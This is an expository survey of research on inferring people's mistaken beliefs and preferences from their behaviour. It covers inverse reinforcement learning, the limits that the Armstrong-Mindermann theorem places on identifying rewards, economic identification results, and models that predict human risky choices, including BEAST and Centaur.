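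The same players performed 18 actions per minute without the assistant and 84 with it, which counts against the idea that they couldn't move their fingers fast enough. They may still have been too slow at deciding what to do. Everyone also seemed to have the same internal model. For each new player, the assistant used a model learned from the unassisted play of earlier players, and the researchers later confirmed that the player's own data led to the same result. This similarity could come from a shared misconception or a shared limit on speed.

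Reddy and colleagues themselves suggest a third explanation, that even people who know the real dynamics perfectly may lack the mental resources to plan with them and may use a simplified model instead. *Frugal inference for control* describes a similar artificial agent. It knows exactly how its world works, but it is penalised for each bit of information in its beliefs about the current state, and it weighs this penalty against those for moving and for missing its target. Such an agent may choose to keep only a rough idea of where things are, and an observer could easily mistake this for ignorance.

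A player with a false belief about the physics might benefit from an explanation, while one with slow reactions needs a slower game. A player who plans with a simplified model may already know everything in the explanation and still need the assistant. To test whether slow reactions are the problem, an experimenter could pause the game and let the player enter a whole series of engine burns in advance. If she then lands safely, slow reactions were probably the problem, but if she still crashes, it was probably what she believed or how she planned.

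### Checking what people believe

Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012) had already run an experiment with a similar design in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*. They asked 25 people to learn the controls of a spaceship by pressing buttons and watching what happened. In six planning rounds, the participants entered a series of button presses to take the ship to a given place. They could also use menus to state what they thought each button did. This gave the researchers a separate report of each person's beliefs, which the Lunar Lander study lacked.

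Like Baker and colleagues, the researchers used Bayes' rule, but they compared possible beliefs about the buttons instead of possible goals. The prior can include knowledge of which misconceptions are common. In 73% of the flight plans, the most probable belief matched the one the participant had stated. This is good evidence that people act on their misconceptions and that a computer can often infer them. When several beliefs fitted the button presses about equally well, the model tended to give them similar probabilities.

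Rafferty and colleagues also applied the method to a game about cell biology, which 127 students from seven schools played in class or at home. In the level they studied, students buy mitochondria and chloroplasts for a microbe that has to survive in sunlight. The method used these purchases to estimate how many of each a student thought best. The estimates predicted scores on a later test. Students whose estimated beliefs were moderate scored highest, which makes sense because the microbe needs both but wastes resources if it has too many. A test score is less direct evidence of what a student believes than a stated belief, though, since able students may do well at both the game and the test for other reasons.

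A Berkeley thesis on the same approach, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, reports that the model inferred people's stated beliefs about as accurately as human observers did, and that feedback based on the model made learning more efficient. It also describes a way to predict how much a game will reveal about its players' beliefs. In one game about learning concepts, the best designs provided twice as much information as an uninformed design. An AI that can choose its training tasks could use the same idea. In the craft example, it would learn more from seeing a four-metre journey and a six-metre journey than the same four-metre journey twice.

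### Reading an internal model from the brain

Researchers can also check beliefs against brain activity. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, studied two rhesus monkeys that used a brain-machine interface to move a cursor to targets on a screen. The interface read the activity of tens of neurons in the motor cortex and turned it into movement by a rule that the experimenters had chosen:

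x_t = A · x_{t−1} + B · u_t + b

where x is the position and velocity of the cursor, u is the neural activity, and A, B and b are fixed. The researchers supposed that each monkey had its own version of this rule, with different values for A, B and b, and that it aimed straight at the target according to that version. They fitted the values to some of the trials and tested them on others.

They also accounted for delay, which Reddy and colleagues' model leaves out. Visual information about the cursor took at least 100 milliseconds to affect one monkey's motor cortex and at least 133 for the other's. Yet the monkeys' commands pointed closer to the target when measured from the cursor's current position than from where the monkeys had last seen it, so the monkeys were evidently predicting its movement. The fitted model reproduces this by starting from the last position the monkey could have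 seen and adding the effects of the commands it had sent since.

Mistaken internal models explained about 65% of the cursor errors, 70% for one monkey and 59% for the other. On many of the roundabout paths, the monkey's commands would have sent the cursor straight to the target if its internal model had been correct. The mismatch remained even though the monkeys were practised at the task and succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Golub and colleagues simulated monkeys with correct internal models and realistic neural noise, and found that noise alone could not produce the result.

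For one monkey, the experimenters also changed the real rule partway through the session. The monkey's estimated internal model gradually moved towards the new rule, then back when they restored the old one. Like the experiments on probability matching and anchoring, this tests the supposed cause directly.

However, the method explained none of the errors when the researchers gave it the cursor's movements without the neural activity. To see why, suppose the interface adds the activity of two neurons to get the cursor's speed, while the monkey believes the second neuron counts double. When the monkey wants a speed of 3, it might produce activity of 3 and 0, for an actual speed of 3, or 1 and 1, for an actual speed of 2. From the cursor alone, the difference between 3 and 2 looks like noise. Someone who can see both neurons can work out that the monkey intended the same speed each time.

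Most AI systems observe only the equivalent of the cursor. Reddy and colleagues learned something useful from behaviour alone, but they assumed that the players' beliefs matched one of 100 versions of a known game. If a person can express the same intention in many ways and the AI observes only the result, it may be unable to tell mistaken beliefs from carelessness.

### Beliefs about things a person can't see

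So far the person has known what state she was in but has been wrong about what her actions do. When she can't see everything that matters, her beliefs also change as she gathers evidence. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) try to jointly infer what she believes at each moment, the assumptions she uses to update those beliefs, and what she wants.

One example is a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears in each box and disappears at random, and a coloured light on the box gives a hint about whether food is there. The animal can travel between the boxes, rest, or press a button to open the one it is at. It gains a reward of 1 for each piece of food and loses 0.3 each time it presses the button. In one box, food really appears with a probability of 0.15 per step and disappears with a probability of 0.05, but the animal believes these probabilities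 are 0.2 and 0.1.

Suppose the animal has just emptied this box and ignores the light. After two steps, the real chance that food is there again is 0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.15, or 27%. The animal believes the chance is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 34%. If it considers only the immediate payoff, it will press the button, because 0.34 is more than the cost of 0.3. An observer who assumed that the animal knew the real rates would have to conclude that pressing costs it less than 0.27.

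The method values actions by what the animal believes, b, instead of by the real state:

Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) · R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(o | a, b) · max over a′ of Q(b′, a′)

where o is what the animal might observe next and b′ is its belief after observing it. Since nobody can see b, the computer alternates between two steps. It uses its current guess about the animal's assumptions and costs to work out what the animal probably believed at each moment. Then it adjusts the guess so that those beliefs better explain the actions, and repeats.

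Wu and colleagues report that this recovers both the internal model and the reward function of their simulated animals. Learning both together gave poor results in Reddy's grid, but here the method was given the structure of the task, which the animals also knew. Only a few numbers were unknown, and all the costs were in units of food. The simulated animals also chose their actions in the way the method assumes, so this tests the calculation and not whether real animals think like this.

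The main obstacle to using such methods on harder problems is that the computer has to find a separate best policy for every possible set of beliefs. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, avoid most of this work by training one neural network on a range of possible worlds, with the assumptions about the world as an extra input. The network learns a policy for each set of assumptions, and the computer can then search for the set that best explains the observed behaviour. In Cashin-Garbutt's interview *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour* (2021), Pitkow describes this as giving the animal's task to a family of artificial agents, each suited to a different world, and finding which agent behaves most like the animal. The method recovered the internal models of simulated agents in a task with continuous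 movement and private, noisy observations, which is closer to ordinary life than opening boxes.

Another way to reduce computation is to simplify the beliefs. *MMToM-QA* (2024) infers a person's goal and beliefs together, but treats her belief about each object's location as separate from the others. If each of ten objects could be in any of eight places, there are over a billion possible arrangements. With separate beliefs, the model needs only ten lists of eight probabilities, but it can't represent linked beliefs, such as a conviction that her keys are wherever her bag is.

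### Beliefs that change along the way

Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's internal model stays the same. This is reasonable for someone who has practised and still finds the controls confusing, but beginners learn quickly. Suppose the person steering the craft discovers that one unit of thrust moves it two metres, so she now commands two units when she wants to go four metres. An assistant that assumes she still holds her old belief will infer that she wants to go two metres and issue one unit, leaving her two metres short.

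The assistant also affects what she can learn. While it corrects her, she commands four units and travels four metres, so everything she sees confirms her mistaken belief. If someone switches the assistant off, she will overshoot as she did on the first day.

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, treat the person's internal model as something that changes with what she observes:

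θ_{t+1} = f(θ_0, states up to t + 1, actions up to t)

θ is the belief in question, such as how strongly a robot arm drifts to one side, and f is the rule by which she learns. Nobody knows what this rule is for real people, so the researchers train a neural network to stand in for it. The network sees how beginners' actions change over time, and the training looks for a learning rule that would make each action close to the best one given what the person believed at that moment.

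This would normally require solving a new planning problem every time the belief changed. Tian and colleagues avoid this by assuming that she thinks in terms of linear dynamics, where effects are proportional to their causes, and has a quadratic reward, where the penalty grows with the square of the error. A standard equation gives the best action for problems of this kind, so the computer doesn't have to search for it. However, these assumptions mean the method can represent only fairly simple beliefs.

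A robot with such a model can plan how to teach. Its reward function penalises both errors in the person's beliefs and changes to her commands, which favours leaving her commands alone once she understands the machine. The robot stopped interfering in all but one of the simulated settings. In that setting, the learner was controlling a robot arm and ignored small surprises, so she never corrected the last part of her mistake and the robot kept changing her commands.

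The researchers then recorded 12 people learning to steer a real robot arm by pointing a finger at a webcam, and used the recordings to train the network. In the test, ten other people had to move the arm around four points in a diamond while software made it drift to one side. In the teaching condition, the robot at first exaggerated the drift, which made people's paths worse but showed them more clearly what was wrong. Their commands then came closer to the best ones than when they learned alone. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.001).

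Participants didn't notice the benefit of teaching. They rated their own performance and understanding no higher with it than without it, possibly because they spent so little time with each robot. The robot was also still adjusting people's commands when their performance was measured, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement lasts after the adjustments stop. But it does show that an AI can help correct a mistaken belief instead of only working around it.

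The network learned from all 12 people's recordings, so the robot taught everyone as if they were the same average learner. Tian and colleagues also warn about people with a particular bias, such as planning only a short way ahead. Because the model doesn't include the bias, training will attribute its effects to the person's beliefs instead. The robot could then exaggerate the drift to correct a misunderstanding the person never had.

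## Can mistaken beliefs be told apart from unusual preferences?

A shop is raffling a poster, and each ticket has a 40% chance of winning. A customer would be equally happy with a ticket or $4 in cash. If she knows the odds, the poster must be worth $10 to her, since 40% of $10 is $4. If she thinks her chance is 80%, the poster is worth only $5. In that case a ticket is really worth $2 to her, and a helpful AI would tell her the odds before she gave up $4 for one.

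Her choice shows only the product of the chance and the value, and many pairs of numbers multiply to 4. The AI can separate the chance from the value by offering her a second choice, between $10 for certain and a ticket in another raffle with the same odds and a $20 cash prize.

| Chance she thinks she has | Value of the poster to her | Value of a ticket for the poster | Value of a ticket for $20 | Her second choice |
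|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $5 | $4 | $16 | The ticket |
| 40% | $10 | $4 | $8 | The sure $10 |

This works because the AI already knows what $20 is worth to her. It also has to assume that she thinks the odds are the same in both raffles and that she doesn't mind risk. If she dislikes risk enough, she will take the sure $10 even though she believes she has an 80% chance of winning, and the AI will wrongly conclude that she knew the odds.

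### When the event changes what the prize is worth

Betting for cash doesn't separate a person's beliefs from her preferences if the event she is betting on changes how much she values money. Suppose she is indifferent between a bet that pays $10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $10 if it stays dry. She may think that rain is 50% likely. Or she may think it is 25% likely but find money three times as useful on a wet day, when she will need a taxi. The two bets are then worth the same to her, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. Raising both prizes to $20 doubles the value of both bets, so she would still be indifferent under either explanation.

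Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. If p(s) is the probability of a state s and u(s, x) is the value of receiving x in that state, a bet is worth the sum of p(s) · u(s, x) over all the states. A person's choices between bets depend only on these products, so we can't use those choices to separate her beliefs from her values.

The usual solution is to assume that a prize is worth the same in every state. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) shows that, under this assumption, an observer can recover people's beliefs from records of what they chose and what then happened, and test whether those beliefs are correct. For example, someone who prefers a bet on rain to a bet on no rain with the same prize must think that rain is at least 50% likely. If it rains on only 25% of the days when she makes that choice, she is mistaken about the weather. Without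 the assumption, she may be right about the weather and choose the bet on rain because she needs more money when it rains.

### Any behaviour fits any reward function

The raffle customer chose sensibly given her beliefs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an AI can infer without that assumption. They suppose that the AI knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her would teach it nothing more. It only has to divide her behaviour into a reward function and a planner.

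They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is one line long, because a planner can ignore the reward function and return the same policy whatever the person wants. Three absurd explanations therefore fit the motorway driver, and everybody else, perfectly:

- She wants nothing at all and follows a fixed rule.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing.
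- She hates everything she does, and always picks the action she likes least.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If an explanation fits, running its planner on its reward function reproduces the person's behaviour, so the explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. Each absurd explanation consists of that program plus a line or two, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

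Favouring simpler explanations also can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Suppose the driver really wants to get home soon and picks the road she expects to be fastest. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner gives another explanation, in which she wants to get home as late as possible but always picks the road she expects to serve that wish worst. Her behaviour is the same in every situation, and the program is only two minus signs longer. An AI that accepted this second explanation would try to get her home as late as possible.

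Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about opposites, assuming that the programming language can express simple operations briefly. They only conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible explanation has to contain many details about human error, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also point out that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that one person may change her mind after hearing an argument. This is reasonable evidence for the conjecture, but their main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even if the sensible explanation were the simplest of all, its opposite would be nearly as simple.

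Whatever policy the AI follows, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function. With two options, an AI that knows nothing about what the person wants can keep its expected loss to half of that maximum by tossing a coin, but it cannot guarantee a smaller one.

### Rational planners have the same problem

A belief-and-constraint model assumes that people plan rationally given some internal model, so it excludes a person who always picks what she likes least. But a strange enough belief can lead to the same choices. Someone who turns up a thermostat may want a warm room, or she may want a cold one and think the dial works backwards.

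This happens in practice too. With only one training task, the inverse soft Q-learning algorithm of Reddy and colleagues could explain any action by a belief that it leads straight to the target, even though the computer was given the target. Learning rewards and beliefs together did much worse than learning the beliefs first, and they cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem to explain why. They add that their algorithm could in principle work with unknown rewards, but that the correct beliefs would then usually be too hard to learn.

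Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s. They call their models dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare them with the methods of machine learning. Their count of the unknowns shows how far behaviour falls short. If there are |S| states and |A| actions, a person's policy consists of |S|(|A| − 1) numbers. Her discount factor, rewards and beliefs consist of

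1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

numbers, even after fixing one reward in each state. In Reddy and colleagues' grid, which has 49 squares and four buttons, that means explaining 147 numbers with 9,752.

Knowing the person's beliefs removes most of these unknowns but still doesn't determine her rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem on this for noisily rational people. However rich the data, an observer can't distinguish a reward function r from

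r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · h(s′) − h(s)

where h is any function that assigns a number to each state. The extra terms move reward from one step to another without changing which plan is best. Rewards that depend only on the state are easier to recover, though even then the dynamics have to satisfy a further condition.

One reward function for the driver might subtract a point for each minute of travel. Another might subtract 20 points when she turns onto the motorway, or 35 when she turns onto the side road, however long the trip takes. On a normal day, when the trips take 20 and 35 minutes, both predict the same choices. If she hears that an accident has made the motorway trip 60 minutes long, the first predicts that she will switch to the side road, while the second predicts that she will still take the motorway.

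In the extreme case, the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Rawat and Rust point out that this fits her behaviour perfectly. It is a noisy version of Armstrong and Mindermann's person who wants to do exactly what she is doing. Economists usually avoid such answers by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, in which the researchers assumed that a reader who quits gets a reward of zero from then on. If an assumption like this is wrong, the other estimated rewards will be wrong too, but the model will still fit perfectly.

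### Why better prediction doesn't help

In *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*, Paul Christiano explains why we can't tell mistaken beliefs apart from unusual preferences just by making a model's predictions more accurate, which is the usual way to improve a model in machine learning. In his "easy" version of the problem, the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It has to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He thinks this version is still wide open.

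Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only enables an AI to imitate her. If the model predicts that a driver will take a closed motorway, an AI that imitates her will take it too. To do better than her, the AI needs a model of her mistakes, so that it can tell which parts of her behaviour to copy and which to correct. Predictive accuracy can't show whether that model is right, because two models can predict the same behaviour but classify different parts of it as mistakes. Christiano suspects that describing all the ways people fall short of their goals is no easier than describing all of human behaviour.

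He makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doubts this holds for designing a city or running a company. His argument therefore matters most for an AI that has to make better decisions than human experts in many areas. The problem is much easier for an AI that only needs to find out whether a driver has heard about an accident.

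Resource rationality is the idea that the human mind makes the best use of limited computation in the environments where it evolved. If so, an AI could work out which errors to expect, which might provide the missing model of mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely difficult, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Christiano likewise thinks the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by what a person wants.

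### What each remedy assumes

People often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others want and how rational they are, and that people didn't learn these assumptions from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, and think a few simple ones might be enough for an AI to infer the rest from data. Each of the following remedies depends on at least one normative assumption.

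If a person's goal in a task is known, an AI can infer her beliefs from her actions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis that gives a server a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. From where players serve, the researchers infer how they think the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning, with some restrictions on the form those beliefs can take. Assuming that players want to win is safe for professionals but less safe for volunteers playing the game Lunar Lander, where someone who crashed on purpose because she enjoyed it would look like someone who misunderstood gravity.

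The AI must also assume that what it learns carries over to tasks where it doesn't know the rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) relies on this assumption even more heavily. It proposes training a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples labelled with the rewards behind them, so the designer doesn't have to specify a planner. But somebody has to provide correct labels, and people have to make similar mistakes in the new tasks.

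**Varied environments.** Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 theorem by Cao and colleagues, which shows that observing someone under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics identifies her rewards up to a constant. Watching the driver on a normal day and again after an accident would separate the two reward functions above. However, the theorem applies only if the AI knows what she believes on both days. If she hasn't heard about the accident, an AI that assumes she has will misread her choices on the second day. Varying the environment also can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite explanation, because its two minus signs cancel in every environment.

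*Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2021) proves that a person's choices can identify both her preferences and her beliefs, even if those beliefs are mistaken. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because the paper assumes much more about the person, including that she plans rationally. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that the result for decisions with a final date requires her rewards and the transition probabilities to stay the same over time. When there is no final date, she must also have correct beliefs about at least one part of the state.

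A simple case shows why a final date helps. Suppose that until Thursday, a café gives out a scratch card with each coffee, and the card may win a free coffee the next day. A customer will pay up to $3.60 for a coffee on Thursday and up to $3 on Friday, when there is no card. If coffee is worth the same to her on both days, the card must be worth 60 cents to her, so she thinks it has a 20% chance of winning a $3 coffee. But if she enjoys coffee more on Thursdays, she may think the card is worthless.

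**Priors on plausible beliefs.** An AI can start by treating some beliefs as more likely than others. The two explanations of the raffle customer predict the same choice between a ticket and $4, so seeing that choice doesn't change their relative probability. If the AI starts out thinking she is nine times as likely to know the odds as to think her chance is 80%, it will still think so afterwards. The answer therefore comes from the prior, which is fine if the prior is based on good evidence about what customers usually know.

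The strongest prior of this kind is the assumption that people's beliefs are correct, which economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust note that many newer methods of inverse reinforcement learning make this assumption without stating it. These methods learn from records of what happened after each action, and assume that people assigned the right probabilities to those outcomes.

*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* describes research that found significant evidence of biased beliefs at Burger King. If the researchers had assumed unbiased beliefs, the effects of competition would have looked substantially smaller than they were. To estimate beliefs and payoffs together, they had to restrict which variables could affect a firm's payoffs, and they needed separate estimates of the firm's beliefs at two values of one such variable.

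Weaker priors allow for some mistakes and exclude others. Reddy and colleagues' prior, for example, allows for a person who mixes up which button makes which move, but not for one who expects a move that no button makes.

The AI could ask the raffle customer what she thinks her chances are. If she says 80%, the poster is worth $5 to her. Economists increasingly ask people about their expectations too. According to the thesis *Expectation, Anticipation, and Identification*, they have spent three decades asking survey respondents to estimate the chances of various events in their own lives, and they use the answers to check or relax their assumptions about beliefs.

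Asking people what they believe assumes that they act on the beliefs they report. Strictly speaking, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to speech too, since speech is behaviour and some planner that has a person lie about everything would fit what she says. But it is a mild assumption that a customer with no reason to lie will report roughly the odds she has in mind. For beliefs that people can put into words, asking is probably the best of the four remedies.

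Sometimes the AI doesn't need to know which explanation is true. Under both explanations, the raffle customer would choose a ticket over $3 and $5 over a ticket. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies this idea to AI systems, examining which actions an AI might take in a new situation, given what its past behaviour leaves uncertain about its model of the world. But explanations that predict the same choices can still differ on what is good for the customer. If she values the poster at $5, the ticket is really worth only $2 to her, but she would still choose it over $3.

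### Do bias models escape the problem?

A bias model gives a definite answer because its designer has already decided what the person believes. Suppose an AI models the raffle customer using prospect theory, with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, and assumes that she knows the odds. A 40% chance then counts as 37%, and the AI infers that the poster is worth about $12.40 to her. It could not settle on that single figure if it allowed that she might think her chance is 80%. A belief-and-constraint model instead leaves her beliefs open and assumes that she weighs probabilities correctly.

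A bias model with few parameters is easier to test, since one loss-aversion parameter has to fit many different choices. But a good fit doesn't show that the parameter measures a bias rather than a preference. A person who turns down an even bet may be making an error, or she may really care more about losses than gains.

Hyperbolic discounting has the same difficulty. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) draws on an earlier result that, without some restriction on what can affect a person's rewards, no data on states and choices could prove a dynamic choice model wrong. Its solution is to look for changes that affect a person's expected future rewards but not her present ones. For example, a gym might announce that regular visitors this month will get a free class next month. Someone who cares about the future should start going more often, while someone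 who discounts it heavily won't. But a person who ignores the announcement may simply not believe it, so the AI has to know what she expects before it can measure her impatience.

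## Which kind of model predicts human choices better?

Even when a person's choices aren't enough to determine what she wants, researchers can use them to test which model best predicts what she will do next. The largest tests use gambles, because an experimenter can generate thousands of them and score every model on the same problems.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They trained several neural networks that differed in how far they could depart from rational choice. The most restricted network learned how much each payoff is worth, multiplied that by the payoff's stated probability, added up the results for each gamble and applied the exponential noise rule. This amounts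 to noisy rationality with a flexible reward function.

| What the network could learn | How often it picked the option most people chose |
|---|---|
| How much each payoff is worth | 81.41% |
| That, and how much each probability counts, as in prospect theory | 82.33% |
| When to use each of two value functions and two probability weightings | 84.15% |
| Anything at all about the two gambles | 84.81% |

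The last network, which contained no psychological theory, was only 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the first. Adding the best possible probability weighting gained less than one percentage point. The first network already includes part of what prospect theory describes, since the value function it learned treats gains and losses differently. Most of the remaining improvement came from letting the value of a gamble depend on what the other gamble offered.

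The networks needed a lot of data to show their advantage. With about as many problems as earlier experiments had used, cumulative prospect theory predicted better than the older version of prospect theory, which doesn't rank the outcomes. With more data, the older version predicted better. An AI that has watched someone make a few dozen choices is much closer to having the smaller amount of data.

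### What theory adds when data are scarce

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes CPC18, a contest that tested prediction from a much smaller dataset. Teams could train their models on people's choices in 210 problems, and had to predict what share of people would choose each option in 60 new ones. Each entry's score was its equivalent number of observations. A score of 10 means you would have to watch ten people choose before their average predicted the next person's choice better than the model does.

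The winning entry, which combined machine learning with a behavioural model called BEAST, scored 23.7. An entry based on BEAST without machine learning came second with 22.7, but the difference was not statistically significant. The only one of the 20 entries that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came 16th.

BEAST stands for "best estimate and sampling tools". As *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* sets it out, a simulated person chooses gamble A over gamble B if

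[ EV(A) − EV(B) ] + [ S(A) − S(B) ] + noise > 0

where EV is her estimate of a gamble's expected value and S is the average of a few outcomes that she imagines. Suppose A is a sure $3 and B is a 10% chance of $40. B is worth $4 on average, so the first difference is −1. If she imagines five plays of B, there is a 59% chance that none of them wins. The second difference is then 3, the total is 2, and she takes the sure $3. If even one imagined play wins, she gambles. Without the noise, this simplified version predicts that 59% of people will choose the option with the lower expected value, which noisy rationality over expected value can't do. Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters predict the opposite choice, because a 10% chance counts as 19%.

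BEAST assumes that people imagine only five plays, which is a limit on thinking, as in a belief-and-constraint model. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes BEAST's mental sampling as "partially biased", so it also partly resembles a bias model.

Plonsky and colleagues compared BEAST with cumulative prospect theory on 48 problems in which people knew the odds and had not yet seen any results. Prospect theory was designed for choices of this kind, while BEAST's main assumptions concern how people respond to results. BEAST scored 15.2 and prospect theory scored 7.2. A version of prospect theory without noise scored just under 1, so it was no more useful than watching one person. BEAST's lead is large, but the comparison wasn't perfectly even, because BEAST's training data also included choices with unknown odds and choices made after feedback.

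Plonsky and colleagues conclude that classical theories assume people understand and believe the odds they read, yet seeing the results of earlier gambles strongly affects people's choices, even when the results add nothing to the stated odds. This fits the belief-and-constraint approach, because someone who half suspects that the real chance is lower than a stated 10% has reason to change her mind after ten losses, while someone who trusts the stated odds does not. BEAST's success suggests that researchers have been too quick to assume that participants share the experimenter's beliefs, though it doesn't prove that people have such doubts, because the model doesn't estimate beliefs. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* uses an earlier contest to argue that a research community can keep to a restricted set of assumptions for decades when others would predict better.

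On Peterson and colleagues' much larger dataset, BEAST predicted choices less accurately than the unrestricted network. Plonsky and colleagues later reported that BEAST-GB, a machine learning algorithm that takes BEAST's components as inputs, outperforms deep learning on large datasets. The published version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), concludes that a behavioural theory can improve predictions even when data are plentiful and the theory predicts poorly by itself.

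A network trained on a large dataset can also learn the quirks of the people who supplied it. In some of Peterson and colleagues' problems, one gamble was plainly worse than the other. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* found that people's choices in these problems were consistently closer to an even split than expected, and attributed this to extra noise in their decisions. A network trained on laboratory data, with noise of this kind added, predicted the large dataset better than any other model that hadn't trained on it. Part of the unrestricted network's advantage may therefore come from learning how often these participants picked a plainly worse gamble, which probably tells us little about what they wanted.

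### Predicting one person at a time

The scores so far measure how well a model predicts a crowd, while an assistant usually has to predict one person. *To each their own theory* (2023) compared theories of risky choice individual by individual and found that almost every theory was the best fit for some group of people. Peterson and colleagues' mixture of two value functions and two weightings explained the most, but prospect theory also did well. An AI that applies the same bias formula to everybody will therefore use the wrong one for many people, even if that formula is the best on average.

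A small neural network can learn a formula for each individual instead. *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2024) describes networks of one to four units trained on tasks in which the chances of a reward change without warning. In the simplest task, a monkey or mouse repeatedly chooses between two actions. One is rewarded more often at first, and later the other is. Each unit holds a number that the network updates after every choice, much as an animal might keep a running estimate of which action is better. The paper compares the networks with more than 30 existing models, some that learn from rewards by trial and error and some that use Bayes' rule.

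The tiny networks predicted the animals' choices better than all of these models. The version published in Nature, *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, reports the same overall result for individual humans and animals across six tasks and eight datasets. Because the networks are small, the researchers could plot how each unit responds to a reward. They found patterns missing from the standard models, such as a learning rate that changes with the animal's current estimate.

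The ideal Bayesian models predicted choices less well than their rivals, which Ji-An and colleagues take as a sign that animals don't behave optimally in these tasks. But an ideal observer knows how the task works, including that the better action can change. An animal that reasoned well from a false belief about how often it changes would also depart from the ideal. The result therefore counts against rationality with correct beliefs but doesn't rule out belief-and-constraint models.

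The networks' flexibility also limits what we can conclude from their success. When the researchers simulated choices by Bayesian reasoners and trial-and-error learners, tiny networks predicted both sets of choices about as well as the models that had generated them. A good fit is therefore compatible with either kind of decision-maker, and researchers have to examine the network's internal workings to tell which kind it resembles.

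The networks also need a lot of data. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, while the standard models have between 2 and 10. The networks needed 500 to 3,000 choices from one individual before they outperformed the standard models. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this number by first training a large network on everybody's choices, then training a tiny one to imitate its predictions for a single individual. For one mouse, this cut the number of choices needed from 3,000 to 350. Collecting 350 choices is practical in a laboratory, but a driver who makes one trip home each evening would take almost a year to supply them.

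### One model for many experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover many kinds of behaviour with one model, Centaur. They described 160 psychology experiments in words, including more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people, and trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on these descriptions to predict each response. They tested Centaur on data from the tenth of participants they had left out of training, and on experiments that weren't in its training data.

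The scores below are average negative log-likelihoods, so a lower score means the model assigned a higher probability to the responses people actually gave. A score of 0.44 is equivalent to assigning each of those responses a probability of 64%, and 0.56 to 57%.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
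| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing among three options after training on two-option versions | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur predicted people's choices better than the specialised psychological models, which included prospect theory, in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. The comparison somewhat favoured Centaur, though, because each psychological model used a single set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could use all of a person's earlier choices in the session to adjust its predictions. Some of its advantage may come from this adjustment. Fitting the psychological models' parameters to each person would also have let them account for individual differences.

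A stricter test is to let the model make a whole series of choices by itself, where each choice affects the next. In a task about exploring two uncertain options, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8, and both explored by similar amounts. In another task, some people repeat whatever has just paid off and others plan ahead using what they know of the task. Centaur's simulated players included both types and mixtures of the two, so it had learned more than how an average person behaves.

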